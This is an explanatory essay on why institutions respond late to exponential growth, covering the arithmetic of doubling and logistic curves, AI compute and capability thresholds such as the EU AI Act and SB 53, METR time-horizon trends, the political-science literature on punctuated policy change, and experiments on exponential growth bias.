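# Why institutions react late to steady exponential growth, and whether AI policy triggers help

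## Exponential growth and policy triggers: the basic ideas

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. In the usual illustration, which the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1989) told as an old French riddle, a water lily doubles in size each day and will cover a whole pond on day 30, choking the other life in the water. The pond's owner decides to leave the lily alone until it covers half the surface, which happens on day 29. The lily doubles every day throughout, but it covers only about 0.1% of the pond on day 20 and about 6% on day 26.

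Epidemics, carbon dioxide emissions and the number of transistors on a chip have all grown by a roughly steady percentage for long periods, and the people responsible for handling the consequences have often acted late. One proposed remedy is the policy trigger, a rule set in advance that requires a specific action once a chosen measure reaches a given level. Companies and legislators have recently written several for artificial intelligence. Whether such rules bring the response forward, make no difference or make it worse depends partly on arithmetic.

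### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at y₀ with doubling time T is y₀ × 2^(t/T) after a time t. For modest growth rates, Meadows estimates the doubling time by dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth. A quantity growing 7% a year doubles every ten years, as world oil consumption did until the 1970s. In each of those decades, the world used about as much oil as in all its earlier history. The same pattern holds for any doubling series (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 makes 15, and the next term is 16), so the total over even a long past is only about as much as the next doubling time will add.

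The chart's scale also affects how the growth looks. On an ordinary chart, where each centimetre stands for the same amount, the lily's curve stays almost flat until about day 25 and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each centimetre stands for the same multiple, such as a factor of ten, the curve becomes a straight line. This makes the growth rate easy to read and to extend, but it also makes the last doubling, which covers half the pond, look no bigger than the first.

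Doubling also limits how much time a one-off clean-up or extra space can gain. In *Lake Algae*, a school exercise from Illustrative Mathematics, a crew arrives one day before algae would cover a lake and clears all but 1% of the surface. If the algae keep doubling daily, they cover the lake again in less than seven days. In an example from NSTA, the US science teachers' association, a population doubles every minute and fills its bottle at noon. Adding three empty bottles gives it four times the original space, which it fills by 12:02.

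### Exponential or logistic?

Ponds have edges, and most growth eventually meets something of the kind. The standard description is the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

where k is the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is practically exponential. As y nears L, the bracket shrinks towards zero. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, which is the turning point, or inflection point.

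The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and begin by doubling every period.

| Period | Exponential, no ceiling | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

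The columns agree to within 2% through period 4. A logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by almost exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 6% of the ceiling it is 6% lower, and at half the ceiling it is half as high. The ceiling therefore becomes evident only as the curve approaches it. If each measurement may be wrong by a factor of two, an observer with a single reading cannot tell the first column from the last until about period 10, when the last has already reached half its ceiling.

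*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that even perfect measurements may not reveal where exponential growth will level off. Early data determine the growth rate but reveal very little about the ceiling, while late data do the reverse. The paper constructs curves that stay purely exponential up to half their ceiling, for which even unlimited, perfect early measurements would leave every higher ceiling equally possible. Analysts who fit an S-curve anyway tend to find a turning point close to the date of their analysis. The paper gives the example of oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and later authors kept announcing an imminent peak while production kept rising.

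It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and expect exponential growth to continue when it won't. Meadows pointed out that Mexico's population of 84 million would double to 168 million in 29 years if it kept growing at the same rate. Growth slowed, and the 2020 census counted about 126 million. An institution that assumes exponential growth may prepare for something that never happens. But if it waits until it can tell from the data which curve it is on, most of the growth may already have happened.

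### Training compute and time horizon

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, which makes large increases look small. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP is a tenfold increase, or a little over three doublings.

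A model's time horizon measures what it can do, rather than the compute that went into it. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes. As the evaluation group METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the term does not refer to how long a model can work unattended, and the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use.

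### What "smooth" progress means

People who call AI progress smooth mean that the trend across many models over several years is regular enough to extrapolate. Progress can be smooth in this sense even if the gains from one model to the next are uneven and the growth rate changes.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's time-horizon analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the human testers take, and found the doubling time much more stable than individual models' horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between testers would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, a possible bias that remains unchecked.

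The horizon can jump sharply from one model to the next. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a rule had taken effect at eight hours, Opus 4.5 would have been below the threshold and Opus 4.6 apparently well above it, though the interval is too wide to be certain. A regular trend therefore helps predict roughly when a rule will start to matter, but is much less useful for predicting which model will trigger it.

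In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's figures for models up to November 2025 and got a turning point of 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months later, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling can hardly have exceeded four and a half hours. Within two weeks of the paper's date, METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of the interval was above that ceiling. Ge and colleagues had presented the curve as a warning that forecasts are fragile, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

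Their other argument has held up better. If overall capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve and each arriving after the last, the total can look exponential for a long time even though every component levels off. On this account, the trend is smooth because new techniques keep arriving, and it ends when they stop. Forecasters could not predict that end from the trend line alone.

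### The four parts of a policy trigger

A policy trigger has a measure, a level, an action and a party bound to take it. In the lily example, the measure is the share of the pond covered, the level is half, the action is cutting, and the owner is the party bound to cut. The problem is the level, because a lily that covers half the pond is only one doubling away from covering all of it.

How low a trigger must be set depends on the lead time, which is the time from when the trigger is crossed until the protective measure works, including measurement, decision and implementation. To finish before the lily covers the whole pond, the owner must act by the time it covers 2^(−lead time ÷ doubling time) of the pond. For a lily that doubles daily, that is an eighth if the job takes three days and less than 1% if it takes a week. A well-placed trigger on a fast-growing quantity will therefore tend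 to go off when there is little to see, and whoever has to act on it may feel foolish. If AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, for instance, a rule with a one-year lead time would take effect only after a tenfold increase. Measurement is part of that lead time, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

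One form of AI policy trigger is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a specified capability, specified safeguards will be in place. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment uses the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The measure is a set of tests of that ability, and the level is the point at which a malicious user would have a substantial chance of success. The action is to ensure that determined users cannot extract the advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), or else to hold the model back. The commitment binds the developer, which may have made it voluntarily or may be held to it by a regulator.

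A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal requirements apply. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets one at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must disclose how they govern their models' risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Crossing the threshold requires a company to publish information but not to stop anything it is doing.

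The European Union's AI Act is an example of a law triggered by capability. Article 51, in DATUREX's reprint, *Classification of general-purpose AI models*, places a model in the "systemic risk" class if suitable technical tests, including benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities". The provider must then notify the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. But the same article presumes that a model has those capabilities once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, so the capability rule relies in practice on a compute threshold.

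One reason to rely on a computing-power threshold is that developers allocate computing power well before training starts, so a provider can know in advance that a model will cross it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a passage from the Act's explanatory preamble, says that providers should give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. A capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do, can only be checked once there is a model to test. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, all of which counts towards the lead time. Karnofsky's answer is to build in a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near, before it is plainly present.

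Compute is only a stand-in for capability. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a static threshold, which stays fixed until someone amends it, gradually comes to correspond to a higher level of capability. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduce, anticipates this by calling the threshold an initial one and stating that it should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

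### Misperception, incentives or procedure

All of this assumes that somebody is ready to act when the threshold is reached. Meadows quotes the biologist Thomas Lovejoy, who said that failure to appreciate exponential increase "leads society to be disastrously sluggish in acting on critical issues", and admitted that he had fully absorbed the point himself only that year. The friend in the algae exercise, who laughs at a warning when about 6% of the lake is green, fits this account.

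The lily's owner could also be late for other reasons. Cutting the lily costs money now, and an owner who cuts on day 20 can never show the neighbours that this prevented a disaster. Or the owner understands the curve and wants to cut on day 25, but needs a permit that takes a week. Legislation can face the same kind of procedural delay. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, contrasts the years that Congress can take to pass a law with the speed of AI.

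Whether a trigger helps depends on why institutions react late. A trigger replaces intuition with a number and settles part of the decision in advance, so it might help people who misread the curve or decide slowly. But if people have incentives to wait, whoever writes the rule has the same incentives to set the threshold high, test late, or change the threshold as the measured value approaches it. We therefore need evidence on whether late reaction comes mainly from misperception, incentives or procedure, and on which of these a trigger can fix.

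## Theory: the cost of delay and why organisations react in jumps

A policy trigger fails if it goes off too late for anyone to do the work it requires. How early it has to go off depends on the doubling time and the lead time.

### Where to put the trigger

The rule for the lily's owner applies to any quantity that doubles every T months and starts to do harm at a level D. The quantity stands at D × 2^(−t/T) t months before it reaches D, so if the protective measure has a lead time of L months, the highest safe level for the trigger is

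D × 2^(−L/T)

The exponent is the lead time measured in doublings. Over an illustrative lead time of 18 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months doubles about 2.6 times, so the trigger belongs at about one sixth of D. If the quantity doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles five times and the trigger belongs at one thirty-second of D. Halving the doubling time squares the fraction, so a change in growth rate that sounds modest moves the trigger a long way.

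Both rates are estimates for AI time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Somebody who wrote a rule in spring 2025 could reasonably have assumed seven months. If the doubling time then turned out to be 3.6 months, the 2.6 doublings between the trigger and D would take about nine months instead of 18. The safeguards would be about nine months late, and the quantity would already be more than five times D when they arrived.

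| Lead time | Trigger for T = 7 months | Trigger for T = 3.6 months | Delay if set for 7 but growth runs at 3.6 | Level when safeguards arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% of D | 31% of D | 2.9 months | 1.8 × D |
| 12 months | 30% of D | 10% of D | 5.8 months | 3.1 × D |
| 18 months | 17% of D | 3% of D | 8.7 months | 5.4 × D |
| 24 months | 9% of D | 1% of D | 11.7 months | 9.4 × D |

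With this pair of growth rates, the delay is always just under half the lead time, but the overshoot grows exponentially as the lead time gets longer. If the mistake is reversed, and the trigger assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months when the real one is seven, it goes off 35 months before the quantity reaches D and the safeguards are ready 17 months early. In experiments, people tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a growth rate chosen by intuition is more likely to make safeguards late than early. Kwa and colleagues did warn that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, and a cautious drafter could have assumed a shorter doubling time for that reason.

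Shortening the lead time has the same effect as lowering the trigger. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an organisation that prepares enough in advance to cut its lead time from 18 months to six can raise its trigger from 3% to 31% of D. It pays for that preparation even if the quantity never reaches the new trigger.

### Measurement error and false alarms

A test that may be wrong by a factor of four either way is uncertain by two doublings either way. Suppose the trigger is set at 1/32 of D, the doubling time is 3.6 months, and the test reads four times too low. When the reading reaches the trigger, the true value is already 1/8 of D, and the safeguards will be about seven months late. To guard against this, the drafter can lower the trigger by a factor of four, to 1/128 of D. But if the test reads four times too high, that trigger goes off when the true value is 1/512 of D, more than 14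 months earlier than necessary.

Errors of this size do occur. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon spans about 3.6 doublings. Cotra attributes this width to the test suite, which had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left few tasks to separate it from a stronger model. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was using. A lower trigger can therefore be easier to check. If harm began at a horizon of 160 hours, for example, a trigger set for doubling every seven months would sit at about 27 hours, in the unreliable range, while one set for doubling every 3.6 months would sit at five hours, which the suite could measure.

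Accounting for failed human attempts is a smaller correction. ErnestScribbler found that it raises the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%. That is at most about half a doubling, or about two months of growth at the faster rate.

Uneven units would be a more serious problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The formula needs the doubling time for the range between the trigger and D, and a rate measured partly on the easier range may not apply there.

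The measure may also differ from what people worry about. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is the entire safety margin in the 3.6-month example. If the harm depends on performance in real work, a trigger tied to the extrapolated horizon would go off far too early. Naam's comparison uses estimates converted from another index, so it is weaker evidence about METR's direct measurements, but it shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

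Lower triggers produce more false alarms even when the measurements are perfect, because growth has more doublings in which to stop before it does any harm. Suppose a quantity has a 10% chance of levelling off at each doubling. Then 24% of the quantities that cross a trigger at 1/6 of D never reach D. The share rises to 41% for a trigger at 1/32 of D and 52% for one at 1/128.

Whether that is too many depends on what each alarm costs. With a trigger at one thirty-second, safeguards that would prevent the harm are worth having if they cost less than 59% of what the harm would cost. A rule that is wrong half the time is still worth using if the safeguard is cheap and the harm would be catastrophic. The rule is much harder to defend if each alarm stops valuable work, and people may stop taking alarms seriously after two or three false ones.

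### Attention and friction

Organisations would not need triggers if they adjusted a little each month in proportion to what they saw. Many political scientists long thought that governments behaved roughly like this. Under this view, called incrementalism, this year's policy is last year's policy plus a small correction.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, made that view testable. If each correction is the sum of many separate influences, the corrections should follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which very large changes are extremely rare. Annual changes in US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003 don't fit this distribution, because too many are tiny or enormous and too few are in between. Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern of long stability and sudden bursts "punctuated equilibrium" and attribute it to limited attention and institutional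 friction.

In Jones and Baumgartner's account, policymakers have more information than they can use. A rational policymaker would respond to a weighted index of many indicators. In practice, policymakers tend to focus on a single indicator and neglect the others until they can no longer ignore them. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where US personnel abused detainees. There was ample information about problems there, but policymakers treated the matter as irrelevant until the press published photographs.

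They illustrated the effect by adding up five sets of random numbers, each representing an indicator, and measuring the kurtosis of the sum. Kurtosis is higher when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. With equal weights, the sum was close to normal, with a kurtosis of 2.94. When one indicator carried 80% of the weight, kurtosis rose to 5.65. An organisation that watches one number can therefore behave erratically even if the world changes in an orderly way. This may be a problem for policy triggers, because a trigger also commits an organisation to watching one number.

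Friction is what makes it hard to get a group to act: bargaining, votes, vetoes, and the effort of noticing that there is a decision to make. Jones and Baumgartner think that political friction blocks the response to weak signals and then gives way once a signal is strong enough, when former opponents may start supporting action. The response to a strong signal can then be larger than the signal, whereas a fixed amount of friction would only make each response smaller. In their computer model, any signal too weak to overcome the friction adds to the pressure in the next period. Over a million simulated periods, more friction always made the output jumpier, though the model still produced fewer extreme changes than occur in real budgets.

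That model used random inputs, but the same rule can be applied to exponential growth. Suppose the need for action grows by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units in successive periods, and the institution ignores it until the accumulated need exceeds 20. The institution does nothing for four periods and then makes a change of 31 units in the fifth. If the doubling continues, each later increment exceeds 20 by itself and gets a response in the same period. So fixed friction would produce one late jump, and then the institution would keep up. If opposition grows with the size of the changes, the institution would fall behind again.

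US Social Security, the federal pension system, shows how long the quiet phase can last even when the problem is understood. According to *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003), the programme covered only 6% of the elderly in 1940. Two presidents wanted to expand it, official commissions recommended reform, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Expansion would also have raised money during the war, because contributions would have come in long before most pensions were paid. Yet Congress made only two very minor adjustments in a decade. Then in August 1950 President Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77%, and real spending rose by 25% in one year and 37% in the next.

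Jones and colleagues also used 305,486 observations to test whether change is more abrupt where there is more friction. Average kurtosis was 6.4 for elections, newspaper coverage and the stock market, where few rules hinder change. It was 22.8 for policymaking steps such as hearings and laws, and 72.4 for budgets. Baumgartner (2009) also found higher kurtosis in institutions where decisions were harder to make, in the United States, Belgium and Denmark.

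The ordering is not perfect, because congressional hearings had higher kurtosis than statutes even though holding a hearing is far easier than passing a law. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values. *A general empirical law of public budgets* later found that budget changes in many Western democracies follow a power law, a distribution with especially heavy tails. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, then warned that the usual plots can misleadingly suggest a power law. This dispute is about the distribution's precise mathematical form and does not affect the basic pattern of many small changes and a few huge ones.

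A bigger limitation is that nobody observes the information institutions receive. The researchers infer from statistical theory that it is roughly normally distributed, and conclude that institutions cause the jumps in policy. The evidence is good that governments change policy in bursts, but much less direct on whether the bursts come late, because budget data do not record when action was needed.

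### Focusing events

It often takes a disaster to end the quiet phase. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes problems, proposals and politics as three streams that run largely independently. Major change becomes possible when they come together in what Kingdon calls a policy window. A crisis can open a window, but rarely alone. It usually confirms a worry people already had, and it leads to a law only if somebody has a proposal ready before people lose interest.

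Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) narrowed the idea to focusing events. These are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or suggest greater harm to come, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The textbook case is the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of March 1989. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a comprehensive oil spill law, but passed one in August 1990. Events had less effect where no organised group was ready to use them. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake preparation, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes.

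Steady growth produces no event of this kind, because each doubling is much like the one before. If a growing hazard causes accidents, most will probably come too late to give enough warning. Suppose the accident rate is proportional to the size of the hazard. Half of the accidents expected before the hazard reaches D will then happen in the last doubling time, because each doubling adds about as many accidents as all the earlier ones together. The share that happens early enough to leave the full lead time is 2^(−L/T), the same fraction as in the trigger formula. With an 18-month lead time, that is one accident in six at a seven-month doubling time and one in 32 at 3.6 months.

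A government that waits for accidents before acting will therefore usually act late, unless an early accident happens to frighten people while the hazard is still small. This is a strong argument for a trigger tied to a measurement. But it assumes that accidents are rarer while the hazard is small, which may be wrong, because new technologies can cause more accidents early on, when their users are inexperienced.

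### The case for waiting

Organisations can have good reasons to delay. An organisation may be unable to recover the money it spends on a safeguard, and if it waits, it may learn that the safeguard is unnecessary. Economists call the benefit of keeping this choice open option value. If a safeguard costs $10 million and there is a 10% chance that growth will level off during the next doubling and make it unnecessary, waiting for one doubling saves $1 million on average, provided the delay does no harm.

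The trigger formula shows when that condition holds. Below D × 2^(−L/T) there is still time to finish the work, so waiting has a benefit and no drawback. Above that level, each month of waiting makes the safeguard a month late. Option value is therefore an argument for waiting until the trigger is reached, but no longer. If the harm is irreversible, acting early also preserves an option. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that a society that develops a wilderness gives up the option of preserving it later.

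The value of waiting also depends on what people will learn in the meantime. Many exponentials level off, but the ceiling is almost impossible to estimate from early data. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to time horizons, because small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. Waiting for one more doubling to see whether growth is slowing may use up a fifth of the lead time without answering the question. Waiting is more useful if people spend the time finding out how the harm would come about or which safeguards work.

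A deeper objection is that nobody can write a sensible rule so early. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, society can control it but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes a similar tension between knowledge and control, and adds that control takes administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as well as technical skill.

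Fast growth makes the dilemma worse. If the trigger belongs at one thirty-second of the harmful level, the drafters must decide what to measure, where to set the trigger and what action it requires before the quantity has grown even that large. They may well choose badly, and the choice can last. Writing a limit into a rule can also make one expert's mistake legally binding. Genus and Stirling cite Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure.

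Collingridge recommended that society make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than wait. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring projects with low fixed costs, and continuing to monitor technologies after they are established. He was wary of large projects with long lead times, such as nuclear power, because mistakes in them take a long time to find and correct. Critics find his division between early ignorance and late entrenchment too neat, since people learn about a technology and shape it at the same time. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide whose interests count or how those people would get real influence.

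Applied to triggers, his advice favours rules in stages. A low threshold can require something modest and reversible, such as better testing or a detailed plan, and a higher one can require the more burdensome safeguards. A false alarm at the first stage then wastes little, and the early work shortens the lead time, so the later threshold can be higher. This only works if the first stage includes real preparation, because a report that nobody acts on leaves the lead time as long as before.

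### What a commitment made in advance can change

Growth from one thirty-second of D to D takes five doublings, and at each one somebody can point out that nothing terrible has happened yet. Without a rule, those who want to act must win the argument every time. A commitment made in advance lets them win it once, when nobody knows exactly whom it will inconvenience. Once the rule is law, the safeguards also go ahead by default, so opponents need a majority to stop them, whereas before, anyone who could block a decision could block the safeguards.

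How much of this a trigger achieves depends on its design. *In good times and bad*, a Brookings paper on legislation under fiscal uncertainty, distinguishes triggers that adjust policy automatically from those that try to force an issue back onto Congress's agenda. It cites the Great Recession, which proved much deeper than forecasters had expected when Congress passed its stimulus law. As the outlook worsened, Congress did little beyond extending some provisions that were about to expire. An automatic trigger would have removed the need for a new decision, whereas a forcing trigger only guarantees a new argument, which can itself do damage. In 2011 Standard & Poor's downgraded US government debt after a standoff over the debt ceiling, a legal limit on borrowing that regularly forces Congress to decide whether to raise it.

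The people who set an automatic rule can still change their minds. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates this problem with houses on a flood plain. A government wants to discourage building there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the sensible policy. The builders foresee this and go ahead. Similarly, a company that expects the government to raise a threshold as soon as it becomes expensive has little reason to prepare for it, so the rule can fail before anyone reaches the threshold.

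Those who want to escape a trigger can also dispute the measurement. Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, found that governments adopt automatic triggers partly to reduce conflict, avoid blame and bind their successors. He also found that these triggers often politicise the statistics and make policy harmfully rigid. A test that is uncertain by two doublings either way gives opponents many grounds for objecting, and some of their objections will be correct.

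A rule that is hard to change will stay in place when it becomes inconvenient, but also when the growth rate has doubled and its threshold is in the wrong place. A rule that is easy to change can be updated to fit new evidence, but it can also be changed to suit whoever it binds. In the United States, raising a threshold in a federal statute normally takes both houses of Congress and the president. A company that has set its own threshold can raise it alone, and has the strongest reasons to do so when one of its models is about to cross the threshold.

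## Experiments on how people misjudge exponential growth

Anyone who sets a trigger by intuition is guessing how quickly something will grow. Psychologists have tested such guesses since the 1970s and found that most people greatly underestimate exponential growth, usually by projecting it as closer to a straight line. This tendency is called exponential growth bias.

### Extrapolating a series

In 1975 William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked what it would be five years later. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) gives the intended answer as 25,000. In some versions of the test, 90% of participants gave less than half of that and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. Drawing the series as a curve did not help, nor did asking for an estimate for each of the five years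 in turn.

Hanjo Hamann pointed out in 2022 that these numbers do not exactly follow an exponential function and that pollution need not grow exponentially. The first flaw matters little, since multiplying 148 by about 2.7 each year still gives roughly 22,000. The second is more serious, because a participant who expected pollution to level off was not necessarily wrong. But the same bias appeared in later experiments with compound interest, where the growth rule is fixed, and the errors increased with the interest rate and the length of the period.

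Wagenaar and Han Timmers described the typical error in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). People apply a constant growth factor, but it is much too small. If the true factor is e^b per step, they continue the series as if it were about e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. At β = 0.2, someone who sees the pollution index nearly triple each year expects it to grow by only 22% a year and predicts about 400.

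A β of 0.2 also makes the doubling time seem five times as long as it is. If the lead time is 18 months and the real doubling time is 3.6 months, a drafter with this bias would expect one doubling in that period instead of five, and would set the trigger at half the harmful level instead of one thirty-second of it.

Wagenaar and Timmers tested a version of the lily problem in 1979. Small squares representing duckweed gradually filled a ten-centimetre pond on a computer screen, and participants had to predict when the squares would cover it. People who underestimate growth in a closed space overestimate how long it will take to fill, so they think they have more time to act than they do.

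More frequent measurements may make people misjudge exponential growth more. Participants who saw only 3, 20 and 148 judged the growth better than those who saw seven numbers covering the same period, probably because the jumps looked more dramatic. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people also made considerably smaller errors when the series was inverted so that it decreased, although even then only about a quarter of those who saw numbers answered correctly. A planner could, for example, report land per person rather than people per square kilometre.

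Lack of effort does not seem to be the main cause. When Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer (2009) offered prizes for accuracy, participants took longer but did no better. In another study, raising the maximum reward from $15 to $75 had no effect, and in a third, people told to use a calculator or pencil and paper did no better than people forbidden to. When Christandl and Fetchenhauer asked participants to describe their reasoning, about a third said they had multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods. Others did this and then added something for compounding, often too little. These mistakes are in the method, so a calculator would not correct them. Advanced economics and business students made the same error, though to a lesser degree.

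### Household finance and the carbon bathtub

Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016) modelled the bias as a mixture of compound and simple interest. A person expects a sum y₀ growing at rate r for t periods to reach

α · y₀(1 + r)^t + (1 − α) · y₀(1 + rt)

where α is 1 for someone with no bias and 0 for someone who ignores compounding. A $1,000 loan at 10% a month grows to $3,138 in a year. Someone with α = 0 expects to owe $2,200, and someone with α = 0.5 expects to owe $2,669. In Levy and Tasoff's survey of the US population, about a third of people ignored compounding altogether.

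The more biased people in that survey had also accumulated fewer assets. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) had already found that more biased households borrow more and save less. These correlations may reflect other differences between people, but a later study still found a link between the bias and retirement savings after controlling for cognitive ability and financial literacy. Later work by Levy and Tasoff also found overconfidence. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) note in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* that the people who know least about exponential growth are especially confident in their forecasts.

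John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney studied a different mistake, in which people confuse a flow with the stock it feeds. Here the flow is the carbon dioxide emitted each year, and the stock is the amount in the atmosphere. Water in a bathtub keeps rising as long as it flows in faster than it drains, even if somebody turns the tap down a little. Similarly, carbon dioxide keeps building up until emissions fall to the amount that oceans and plants remove. Anyone who misses this will underestimate the lead time before emissions cuts work.

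### What reduces the error

During the pandemic, researchers tested the bias on a quantity that participants were following in the news. In the second half of March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to guess the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did.

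In a second experiment, some participants first read a three-sentence warning about this mistake, which also said that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses improved and they supported social distancing more, though the doubling time may have influenced them as much as the warning did. A third experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone the current count and the doubling time. Half then estimated the count 15 days ahead in one go, and half did so in five three-day steps. Those who worked in steps gave final estimates that were 173% higher, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Steps had not helped in 1975, but here each step was exactly one doubling, which is easy to work out. The evidence on attitudes is weaker than the evidence on estimates, because differences in support at least this large would turn up about once in every 40 or 50 experiments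 even if the instructions had no effect.

The wording of the question can matter even more. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. In the scenario, a country with 974 cases can cut daily growth from 26% to 9%, which is equivalent to lengthening the doubling time from three days to eight. Each student read one of these two descriptions and estimated either how many cases the country would avoid in 30 days or how much time it would gain before reaching a million cases.

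| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate | Cases avoided | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Doubling time | Cases avoided | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Daily growth rate | Days gained | 50 | 60 | 44% |
| Doubling time | Days gained | 50 | 50 | 36% |

Expressing growth as doubling times reduced the error, but asking about time reduced it much more. This is encouraging for triggers, because whoever sets one needs to know how many months remain before the harm. Individual errors can still be large when the median is correct, and more than a third of the students in the best condition underestimated the time gained.

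Knowing about the bias did not protect people from it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) includes a further analysis of the two groups that were asked about cases. In that analysis, 83% of participants given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought most other participants had guessed too low, but most of them had guessed too low themselves. They also underestimated the benefit of slowing the disease by more than their own estimates of fast and slow growth implied. A government that asks the public to accept restrictions therefore has to overcome a larger error than the public's underestimate of how fast the disease grows.

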